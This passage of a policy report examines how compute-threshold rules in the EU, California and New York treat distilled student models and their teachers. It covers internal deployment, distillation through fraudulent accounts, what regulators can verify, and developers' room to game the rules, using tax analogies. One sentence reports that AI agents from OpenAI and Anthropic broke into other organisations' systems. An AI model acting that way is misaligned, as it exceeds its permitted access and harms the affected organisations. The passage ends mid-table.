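An owner could also sell the students and never release the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. If duties begin only when a model reaches the market, the teacher has none, and neither do students whose own compute counts are low. They note that whether this works depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether regulators look for models that companies use only internally.

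Under a student-only rule, the reference owner could do this without changing the pipeline. Under a generation rule, it would have to generate slightly less text. An inheritance rule would prevent this, because the teacher's training counts whether or not the teacher is for sale.

By keeping the teacher internal, the owner would give up the revenue from selling its best model, so this makes most sense for a teacher that is too expensive to run for customers. The owner could also withhold the teacher only temporarily. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could train and sell several students in that time.

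Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, released or not. This would stop the owner, but because the rule has no minimum, it would also cover a hobbyist who distilled a few thousand of a frontier model's answers into a tiny model. Pistillo and Villalobos considered their proposals manageable because fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024. But that figure includes only the companies that own large teachers, and many more organisations could train students on those teachers' outputs. As Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, a team of six built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's models.

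Their other suggestion, the tenfold adjustment for distilled models, would spare the hobbyist but still cover the reference student, whichever company trained it.

### Whether the laws reach internal models

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. One recital excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It also exempts a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights.

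The argument for coverage relies on the Act's rules for AI systems, which combine a model with other software. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and the same recital treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. A teacher connected to software that sends it prompts and filters its answers could well be such a system. The Act exempts models and systems made solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. EU chemicals law separates small, controlled experiments from research aimed at a product, and by that distinction, generating training data for a commercial student looks like product research.

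The owner could reply that running the teacher is part of developing the student, and that the Act does not cover development work before a model reaches the market. Pistillo interprets that exemption as covering work on a model before its first use, but not the use of a finished model for further research. If that interpretation is right, the exemption does not cover running a finished teacher to develop a student.

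The owner's better defence is the teacher's location. If the teacher runs in Texas and only American staff use it, the owner has probably not put it into service in the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but this teacher's output is training text that stays in Texas. The Act probably covers an unreleased teacher that European staff use to make commercial students, but it may well not cover one that is run and used entirely outside the EU.

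California's law is clearer. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it never releases the model. A large frontier developer must assess the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. According to Cooley, it must also send summaries of those assessments to the state every three months, unless the company and the state agree on another schedule.

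The public would learn less about the models than the state would. Suppose the reference pipeline were two and a half times as large, with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training the teacher and 9 × 10²⁴ for training the student. The company would not have to publish a transparency report on either model, because it doesn't deploy the teacher and the student isn't a frontier model.

New York's amended act will require similar summaries from January 2027, but according to Cooley, it covers only frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. An owner could train and run the teacher elsewhere and sell only the student in New York. The act would then not cover the teacher, and the student would be below the act's threshold.

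### Permission to use a teacher

A company that owns a teacher can also decide who else may train models on its outputs. Large closed laboratories generally forbid customers to use their outputs to train competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Lichtenberg (2026) described the accusation as a new turn in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

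The 16 million exchanges would take about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the EU threshold, if each produced 2,000 tokens and Claude were as large as the reference teacher. A generation rule would therefore add very little to the student's count. An inheritance rule would add the teacher's whole training run, but only if the student's developer admitted to using the teacher. A company that opened fake accounts is unlikely to admit this, so the inheritance rule would mostly affect entrants that paid for access openly.

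An inheritance rule would also give owners a new way to hurt a rival. If an owner convinced the regulator that a rival had distilled the owner's teacher, the rival's model would inherit the teacher's compute and could become subject to frontier duties. Some of these accusations would be true, but owners would have a reason to make them even when they were false.

Anthropic has since made its models harder to copy. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in one of the company's experiments, a student trained on full records of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

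The defences are meant to keep the full records from outsiders, but Anthropic can train its own students on those records. The gap of 8.6 points therefore roughly measures, on a single test, how much better an owner's student could be than one from an outsider who sees only the summaries, an advantage that no counting rule would change.

The defences also affect honest customers. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for startups, educational accounts and security researchers, because distillers had exploited those routes most often. 许 reports that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, and that the company has charged for blocked requests since September 24. A customer that sent 10 million legitimate requests could therefore pay for up to 10,000 that were blocked. Anthropic also loses money, because it has turned away trillions of tokens of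 paid traffic from distillers. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of the reference teacher's size takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so distillation on that scale would begin to matter under a generation rule.

Politicians in Washington have mostly treated unauthorised distillation as theft by foreign rivals. In July, *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reported that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to deter such distillation with export controls and sanctions, and that a White House memorandum had called foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. The bill was evidently not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called for its passage. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal that would involve NIST,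 the federal standards agency.

These measures target foreign companies, but private terms of service also bind new American and European companies. A lenient counting rule does little for a company that can't lawfully use a good teacher. Under the student-only rule in particular, a company that owns a teacher can leave the teacher's compute out of its count, while a company without one has to count all the compute it trains with.

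### Open-weight teachers and the price of data

An entrant can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and use it as a teacher if the licence allows. The entrant then knows the teacher's size, so it can calculate the generation compute itself. Reflection AI, an American startup, released an open-weight model called Beam in October. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time.

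Generating 10 trillion tokens with Beam would take 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would bring the reference student's total to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a generation rule. Even under an inheritance rule, the student would stay below the EU threshold unless Reflection had trained Beam on more than about 43 trillion tokens. However, Beam might not be as good a teacher.

Many other open-weight models come from China, and American procurement rules may make them less useful as teachers. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's 2027 defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models", including those substantially derived from a restricted model through distillation. The bill was still a proposal in October.

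The ban could affect American companies that never used a Chinese model directly. NVIDIA's open dataset from August 2025 contains text generated by DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. A company that trained a student on it and wanted to sell to the Pentagon would have to establish whether the student was "substantially" derived from those models. A company that generated all its synthetic data with its own teacher would not have this problem.

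Counting rules would also affect data prices. Suppose the reference dataset is worth $9 million to both the entrant and a company that already has systemic-risk duties. Under an inheritance rule, using it would add $5 million to the entrant's compliance costs and $1 million to the other company's. The entrant would then pay at most $4 million for the data, while the other company would pay up to $8 million. Vendors would have more reason to sell to companies that already had large models.

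Text from small teachers would become relatively more valuable because it would add little to a student's compute total. This would benefit vendors that rewrite web pages with small models and buyers that need cleaner text more than a strong teacher's reasoning. Under a generation rule, buyers near the threshold would pay extra for data with good records of the teacher's size and the discarded tokens.

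Open-weight developers in the EU have another reason to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, because open-source models with systemic risk lose their exemption from some documentation duties. Meyers and colleagues argue that the Act may already discourage openness, because providers can't easily monitor how people use a model after its release. A rule that took more distilled students over the threshold would discourage openness further.

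### Revenue tests

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates. If both states adopted an inheritance rule, a small entrant that trained its student on text from the larger teacher (1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would become a frontier developer. By Cooley's account of the New York act, the entrant would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with the student's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

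A small entrant exempted by the revenue test would not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the regulator summaries of its risk assessments, file New York's ownership disclosure or pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. A large owner would already have all these duties for its teacher. The revenue test would therefore remove most of the disadvantage that an inheritance rule creates for small companies. The entrant would get no similar relief in the EU.

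However, revenue is a poor guide to which companies are new to AI. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales would have the full set of duties for its first distilled model. A startup with rich investors and no sales would have only the lighter duties, even if it trained the larger teacher itself, for about $135 million at $2 per chip-hour. Zhou reports that NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI and may deepen its involvement. The investment would not count as Reflection's revenue, but NVIDIA's own revenue would count if it took control of Reflection.

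New York's original act defined large developers as those that had spent at least $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and at least $100 million on compute in total. That test would have covered the startup with the $135 million teacher. It would have exempted both the small entrant and the carmaker, as long as neither had spent much on other frontier models, even though the act then had a distillation clause. Meyers and colleagues prefer to count users, which they consider much harder to game. A test based on users would also give entrants time to grow, but nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download.

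Any relief for small companies reduces safety. An entrant's student model can be as capable as the teacher owner's, but the owner may have tested its version more thoroughly. Anthropic has said it worries that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A revenue test would exempt many of the developers that had distilled a strong model and had the fewest staff to test it.

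### Evidence on market concentration

The compute rules are too new for there to be much evidence of their effect on competition, but studies of other rules offer some guidance. Garicano and colleagues found that French labour laws benefited small firms, which were exempt. This suggests that a size test can protect small companies, and an inheritance rule without one lacks that protection. California's emissions programme mainly changed the behaviour of companies that had difficulty raising money, and AI entrants are more likely than incumbents to have the same difficulty.

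Meyers and colleagues argue that a few companies could gain considerable influence if they are the only ones able to build the largest models and smaller developers depend on those models' outputs. They see distillation as one way competitors respond to the risk of an oligopoly. They support this view with argument rather than measurement, and their work comes from a think-tank project that Amazon and Microsoft supported. If they are right, a rule that makes distillation expensive for entrants would weaken a check on the largest companies.

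Laboratories' own restrictions probably limit entrants more than any counting rule currently does. EU, California and New York law do not count a teacher's training compute toward a separately trained student's total, but a laboratory's terms of use and filters can stop a company from using the teacher at all.

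## What a regulator can check

A company that distils through fake accounts will not disclose its teacher model, and an honest buyer of synthetic data may not know which model produced it. The effect of a counting rule therefore depends on how much of a student model's total compute a regulator can verify without relying on the developer, which so far is very little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that companies report, and have no independent technical way to confirm them.

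### Evidence for each quantity

The counting rules draw on five quantities, and different companies hold the evidence for them.

| Quantity | Main evidence | Who holds it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | Parameter and token counts, chip logs | The student's developer, and its cloud provider for chip-hours | Usually within a factor of 2 |
| Generation compute | Teacher's active parameters, number of tokens it wrote | Whoever ran the teacher | Up to a factor of 2 with good logs, 10 or more without |
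| Discarded samples | Logs from before filtering | Whoever ran the teacher | Very small with logs; otherwise a factor of 2 for the reference dataset, or 10 if one sample in ten survived |
| Teacher's training | Parameter and token counts, chip logs | The teacher's developer | Usually within a factor of 2, given its records |
| Number of students | Release lists, records of internal runs, data sales | Every company that uses the teacher holds a part | Unknown |

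The compute used to train the student itself is the easiest to check. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, calculates this figure in two ways for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed one that accounts for long training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Chip-hours are a rougher guide, because training a language model typically uses 20% to 60% of a chip's peak speed. A regulator that did not know the percentage could estimate either 1.4 × 10²⁴ or 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the reference student's 2 million H100 hours.

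Chip-hours are even worse for measuring generation compute, as the sixteenfold gap between the two estimates for FinePhrase showed. Token logs avoid this problem, and they are usually complete before the student's training run because the developer has to finish the dataset first. If the developer notifies the Commission just before that run, as the study recommends, it must forecast the training compute but can report the generation compute from its records.

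The EU's AI Office may know more about the teacher's training than the student's developer does. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market must document the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give the AI Office the documents on request. The teacher's owner might never give these figures to a customer.

Miscounting the students by one can change a result, because all of the reference teacher's students fall below the EU threshold once there are nine.

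### The EU's 30% margin

Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first estimate of compute. The European Commission's guidelines allow any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, because precise figures can be hard to get, for example before training has finished.

The reference student's true total under the EU's approach is 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any report between 8.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.66 × 10²⁵ is within the margin, and that range includes the 10²⁵ threshold. Two developers with identical students could both report in good faith and only one would notify the Commission. More generally, a developer could stay within the margin while reporting 10²⁵ FLOP or less for a model whose true total is as high as 1.3 × 10²⁵.

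The Commission did not intend developers to use the margin to lower their estimates. A developer whose logs show 1.16 × 10²⁵ can't honestly report 8.9 × 10²⁴ as its best judgement. But the AI Office would have to show that the developer knew its figure was too low, which is hard when several methods are defensible. The margin does not cover large omissions. A developer that left out generation compute would report 3.6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the true total.

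Even careful developers may struggle to keep their compute estimates within the 30% margin. *Training Compute Thresholds* compares hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and finds that they differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. With a gap that size, a developer that reports the lower estimate when the higher one is right is off by 40% of its reported figure, which is outside the margin. In the reverse case, the error is 29%, just inside it.

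The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This reduces the effect of choosing a convenient method but doesn't settle close cases. If the parameter-based estimate for the reference student were 1.16 × 10²⁵ and the hardware-based one were lower by a factor of 1.4, the mean would be 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

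### Which checks can find a hidden teacher

The study describes several ways to test a developer's report. Most look for large training runs, so they provide more evidence about the student model than about its teacher.

| Check | Student's run | Teacher run by the developer | Teacher run by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Yes | Only if the chip records cover it | No |
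| Cloud records | Yes, on rented chips | Shows computation but not its purpose | Only through that company's cloud provider |
| Customer identification | Shows who rented the chips | Shows who rented the chips | Can expose an affiliate |
| Unusually good performance | Can suggest under-reporting | Can suggest a teacher | Can suggest a teacher |
| Whistleblowing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the informant knows |

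A regulator can compare a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, since a large gap may mean that the developer has left something out. The study gives a tenfold gap as an example of an implausible difference, but that limit is too loose for distillation. If the reference developer submitted chip records for both the teacher and the student, but a parameter-based estimate for the student alone, the two figures would differ by a factor of 3.2. They would differ by a factor of 5.4 if the teacher had supplied probabilities for all 20 trillion training tokens. Estimates made in good faith usually agree within a factor of two, so a limit of three would catch both cases. No limit would help if the teacher ran on a separate cluster and the developer submitted records only for the student's cluster, because both estimates would then be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

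Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and over what kind of network. Ansari rates this as a check that regulators could use today. Classifiers trained on such data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Customers doing distillation may not need to disguise it, because a teacher model generating training data does much the same computation as a chatbot answering the public. Software that looks for training runs would probably label both as ordinary use. The regulator would need the developer's customer traffic to tell the two apart.

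Regulators may also struggle to get the records. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and according to the study, it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the AI Office any authority over cloud companies' data. The study suggests that developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance. Some developers own their chips or belong to the same group as their cloud provider, which makes their records less independent.

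A regulator could require cloud companies to verify who rents large amounts of compute, much as banks identify their customers under anti-money-laundering rules. If the records included each customer's corporate structure and owners, they might reveal a subsidiary that exists to run a teacher model. They would not show what the subsidiary computed, and a customer could stay under a reporting limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies.

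The reporting threshold for clusters can be too high to cover distillation. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size, running at half of peak speed, could generate the reference dataset and train the student in 27 days.

Searching for undeclared clusters has similar limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A thousand chips could train the reference student in 12 weeks. The paper also cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the facilities for only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

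A regulator could also investigate models that perform better than their declared compute would predict. This is the only technical check on the list that can detect a teacher's effect no matter who ran the teacher, because it examines the finished student. But the signal may be weak. By the formulas of Busbridge and colleagues, the reference student matches an ordinary model trained with 2.75 times as much compute. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, they deliver the same gain in about 13 months, so a student with a good teacher looks much like a model from a developer with slightly better methods. Outsiders also misjudge compute in ordinary cases, as they did with Anthropic's 2026 models. Unexpectedly good performance can justify asking for records, but it can't show how much text the teacher generated.

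An employee may know that a supposed research run produced the training data, or that a data vendor is really a subsidiary. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But the regulator can't rely on whistleblowers coming forward, and an engineer who bought text from a closed model won't know the model's size.

Sellers of closed models know how much compute their models used and how much text each customer has taken. Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese laboratories suggest that a regulator could use a seller's logs to identify an undisclosed teacher model, though it would have to check the evidence carefully because the seller is a competitor.

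Computation would be harder to misreport if chips metered it themselves. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they are meant for debugging and aren't secure. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have it. Such a meter would count both the teacher's and the student's operations, but it would not show which student the teacher's operations were for.

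### Itemised accounts and cost thresholds

Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemised, auditable report that justifies each estimate and exemption. They compare it to the financial records companies file with governments, which help officials find problems and make companies more careful. The reference developer's report would have separate entries for the teacher's size, the 10 trillion tokens it generated, the 5 trillion the developer discarded and the student's training.

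A developer required to itemize its compute could still dishonestly leave out the teacher model's. But that would be a specific false statement, which a regulator could disprove with an invoice, a chip log or a former employee's account. If the developer only had to report a single total, it could say it had used a different counting method.

The separate cost threshold that Casper and colleagues propose would also guard against error or fraud, especially for bought data. If the developer paid $9 million for the reference dataset and $4 million to train the student, an auditor could confirm the $13 million total without learning anything about the teacher. *Training Compute Thresholds* equates 10²⁵ FLOP with about $7 million; at $2 per chip-hour, the same compute would cost about $11 million. The $13 million would exceed a threshold set at either figure.

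According to the study, cost thresholds offer little benefit. It is unclear whether salaries and experiments belong in the total, and the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, $7 million would buy 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold. These are good reasons not to replace the compute threshold with a cost threshold, but weaker reasons not to use both, since a cost threshold would cover some purchases whose compute nobody can verify.

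### Whether developers can isolate generation compute

Some in the industry say that developers can't measure generation compute at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that doesn't name its author, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track this compute. It also asked for lighter treatment of platforms that offer models to customers, which suggests that a large cloud company wrote it, but that is only a guess.

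The submission argues that developers are unlikely to include a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture. The compute used to generate the dataset therefore has no direct connection to the data the model learns from, and isolating the compute behind the part they use is "technically infeasible".

The final guidelines don't require developers to isolate that part. The reference developer counts all 10 trillion tokens at 800 billion FLOP each, regardless of which ones the student is trained on. Even a rule that counted only the tokens kept would be workable, because each token from a given teacher takes about the same compute. The developer would need to label each document with the model that generated it. NVIDIA published token counts by model for the web portion of its August 2025 collection, so at least one large company keeps such records. The submission also supports compute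 as a metric, partly because companies will already have to track it to calculate their energy use.

The objection is stronger when many projects share one library of data. Suppose a company's 400-billion-parameter teacher has generated 100 trillion tokens over several years, using 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new student trains on 5 trillion of them. If the other 95 trillion count as discarded data, the student is far above the EU threshold. If they belong to other projects, its generation compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its total is 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

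The guidelines do not cover this case directly, but a sensible reading of their rule on discarded samples would count discarded tokens only if the developer considered and rejected them for this student model. Companies would have to record how they chose their data, which would be burdensome but feasible. For old datasets without logs, they could only estimate the number of these tokens.

### The AI Office and New York's new office

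The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In the most serious cases, it can have a model taken off the market. The power to demand documents matters most for checking compute, because an evaluation shows what a student model can do, not how its developer made it. That power applies to model providers, so a vendor that sells only datasets is probably outside it.

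The office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the responsible unit had 36 staff in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in late September. AI Founders (2026), in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, and expects enforcement to follow complaints more than routine audits until the team grows.

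*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, partly so that a small staff can concentrate on the most advanced models. The reference student would then be below the threshold under every counting rule.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, which leaves the safety unit with roughly one person per provider.

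Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said publicly in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In October, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the EU AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests may have been part of the August round or separate.

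Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. None of these accounts mentions a check on training compute. The office may have asked about it, since every provider must document it, but there is no public sign that the office has tested a reported compute figure.

New York's new office has no enforcement record because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January. The office could use its rule-making power to ask large developers for itemised accounts of generation compute, but it probably could not demand them from a company whose distilled models were all below the act's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

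### Low, medium and high enforcement capacity

A regulator with *low enforcement capacity* sees the developer's report, public information and the released model. It can recalculate the student's training compute from the declared parameters and tokens, and it may notice a model that performs suspiciously well. It has to trust the developer about generation compute, discarded samples, the teacher's training and the number of students.

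With *medium enforcement capacity*, a regulator can also demand internal records from the developer and its affiliates (the group), and it has enough auditors to trace a dataset from the teacher's logs to the student's training run. It can check everything done within the group, including discarded samples, the training of the group's own teacher and the number of students the group trained. If the group bought data from an independent company, the regulator can confirm the price but not the compute used to produce the data.

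With *high enforcement capacity*, the regulator can also obtain records from data vendors, API sellers and cloud companies, at home and abroad, and match them against the developer's account. It can then check all five quantities, including how many students other companies have trained from the same teacher. It can still miss work that nobody recorded or that took place on chips it doesn't know about.

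The AI Office has most of the legal powers for medium capacity, but about 40 people can examine only a few pipelines in such detail, so its capacity is closer to low for most providers. New York could reach medium capacity for large developers if it writes the necessary rules and hires auditors. High capacity would require authority over cloud companies and data vendors in several countries, which neither office has.

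## Which counting rule leaves the least room for gaming

Developers can lower their totals under a counting rule by legally moving work into whatever the rule exempts, or by leaving compute that nobody can verify out of their reports. Closing an exemption usually adds unverifiable compute to the count, because narrow rules mostly exempt compute that regulators struggle to see. Tax authorities have faced the same problem for much longer, and economists have measured how companies respond.

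### Exemptions and the tax base

A tax base is whatever a tax applies to, such as income or sales. When a government raises the tax rate, people report a smaller base, partly because they earn or buy less and partly because they shift income or spending into exempt forms. The strength of this response, which economists call an elasticity, depends heavily on how much the law exempts. In a simple model where people divide their spending among goods in fixed proportions, the elasticity of taxable income equals the exempt share of spending, after correcting for the tax making people poorer. It is 0.1 if the tax covers 90% of spending and 0.5 if it covers half.

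Lawmakers therefore partly choose how strongly taxpayers respond. *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income* (Kopczuk, 2003) found support for this in American tax records. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and broadened the tax base by removing many deductions. Kopczuk estimated that the Act made raising one more dollar of tax cost the economy 2 cents less, and that about half of that reduction came from the broader base.

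A compute rule with fewer exemptions gives developers fewer places to move work so that it goes uncounted. Closing an exemption matters more when the duties above the threshold are expensive. But someone has to check every item lawmakers add to the count, so the best rule usually leaves some compute out.

Even well-meant exemptions leave room for gaming. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the law doesn't discourage it. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises against this because safety work and capability work are often hard to separate. If the reference developer could label 2 trillion of its teacher's 10 trillion tokens as safety data, the student's total would drop from 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁵, which is not above the EU threshold. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification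 that an auditor could check, which helps only if the regulator has auditors.

### Pakistan's minimum tax

Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, asked what a government should tax when it can't check everything. In their model, a company pays

T = τ × (y − μ × ĉ)

where τ is the tax rate, y is the company's turnover, ĉ is the costs it reports and μ is the share of those costs it may deduct. If μ is 1, the tax falls on profits, and if μ is 0, it falls on turnover. A profit tax is better when everyone reports honestly, because it gives companies no reason to produce less. But each invented dollar of costs saves the company τ × μ dollars. When companies can misreport, the best μ is always below 1. It gets lower the more strongly misreporting responds to tax, compared with production.

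Pakistan's tax system allowed the team to measure the misreporting. For most of the years studied, a typical company owed 35% of its profits or 0.5% of its turnover, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover, and a company can reduce its tax by inventing costs only while its reported profits are above that rate. In an example from Microeconomic Insights' *Designing tax policy in high-evasion economies*, a company with a true profit rate of 3% inflates its costs until it reports about 1.4%. The incentive to produce hardly changes at that point, so a cluster of companies reporting profits near that rate suggests invented costs.

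Best and colleagues looked for the cluster in 23,147 yearly observations from corporate tax returns from 2006 to 2010. They found a large one at 1.43%, with an excess of about 4.5 times the number of companies they would have expected in a band 0.2 percentage points wide. Some small, recently registered companies paid only 20% tax on profits, and their cluster appeared at 2.5%, as the arithmetic predicts. The main cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax. It returned in 2009 and moved to 2.86% in 2010, after the turnover tax rate had doubled.

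Companies below the switching point filled in as many of the tax return's 42 cost lines as before. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the cluster, that companies owing the turnover tax had stopped bothering to list all their costs.

The team estimated that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income, although the estimate for one group of companies was only about 15%. In a simulation, replacing the profit tax with a turnover tax of about 0.5% raised revenue by 74% without reducing companies' total after-tax profits. The simulation leaves out an important cost of a turnover tax, which falls on the same goods again at each stage of production.

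Companies can misreport a crude base too. Lobel, Scot and Zúniga (2024) found in *Corporate Taxation and Evasion Responses* that companies in Honduras reported substantially less revenue when the government taxed revenue. The drop was smaller where third parties also reported the companies' revenue to the tax authority.

### What corresponds to a turnover tax

In Pakistan, the broader tax base was also easier to check, because a turnover tax ignores costs, which were the figures that companies invented. An inheritance rule becomes broader by adding the teacher's training and generation compute, which are the figures that developers can most easily hide. Pakistan's experience therefore doesn't show that a regulator with few staff should choose the broadest compute rule.

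The closest counterpart to the turnover tax is a student-only rule with a lower threshold. If the EU counted only the student's training and set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the reference student, at 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed it whatever its developer said about the teacher. The regulator would need to check only the student's training compute, which is the easiest figure to verify.

A lower threshold would also cover models that were trained without a teacher and are weaker as a result. Based on Kumar and Manning's figures for April 2025, and assuming models are spread evenly within each tenfold range of compute, it would have added about 15 models to the 30 already above 10²⁵. The Commission can change the threshold, though *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends raising it.

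Checking only some of the figures may achieve little. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that most companies failed to respond when Ecuador's tax authority notified them that outside records showed more revenue than they had reported. Those that did respond reported more revenue but also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar, so the government collected little more tax. A developer could do the same under a generation rule. If a regulator proved that a teacher had 400 billion parameters instead of the declared 200 billion, the developer could halve the number of discarded tokens it claimed, or reclassify some as failed experiments, to offset part of the increase in its counted compute.

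### Comparing the rules

The following comparison is this report's own analysis, based on the reference pipeline. A developer still gains from gaming a rule if the duties it avoids would cost more than the gaming itself plus the expected penalty.

We assume the developer has no other model with systemic-risk duties in Europe, so avoiding those duties for the student saves the illustrative $5 million. If the regulator catches a false report, the developer pays a $15 million fine and still has to meet the duties, for a total of $20 million. Computing costs $2 per chip-hour. The detection rates are guesses based on what a regulator could see at each level of enforcement capacity.

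| Response | Rules that reward it | Student's total | Cost to the developer | Chance of being caught: low, medium, high capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil instead of training an equally good model directly | Student-only | 3.6 × 10²⁴ instead of 9.9 × 10²⁴ | About $2 million | Legal |
| Use a 320-billion-parameter teacher, trained for longer | Generation | 10²⁵ instead of 1.16 × 10²⁵ | About $12 million | Legal |
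| Publish the dataset | Generation with a public-data exemption | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Loss of exclusive use | Legal |
| Leave the developer's own teacher out of the report | All except student-only | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Almost nothing | 10%, 80%, 90% |
| Buy the text from a vendor with poor records and assume a 40-billion-parameter teacher | Generation, inheritance | 4.4 × 10²⁴ or 9.2 × 10²⁴ | $1 million (assumed) | 5%, 15%, 80% |
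| Train 99 tiny extra students | Sharing | 4.2 × 10²⁴ instead of 5.96 × 10²⁵ | About $3 million | Legal |

Using the longer-trained teacher loses money because it costs $12 million and saves only $5 million. Leaving out the developer's own teacher has an expected penalty of $2 million at low capacity and $16 million at medium capacity, so it is worthwhile only at low capacity. Buying from the vendor costs $4 million at medium capacity, including the expected penalty, and $17 million at high capacity.

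The next table gives the lowest total that a developer can report for a model as good as the reference student, using any response that survives. By the formulas of Busbridge and colleagues, training such a model without a teacher takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the lowest total equals that figure, the developer gains nothing by gaming, and a lower total means more room for it. The totals leave out changes that save real compute, such as discarding less text.

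| Counting rule | Low capacity | Medium capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
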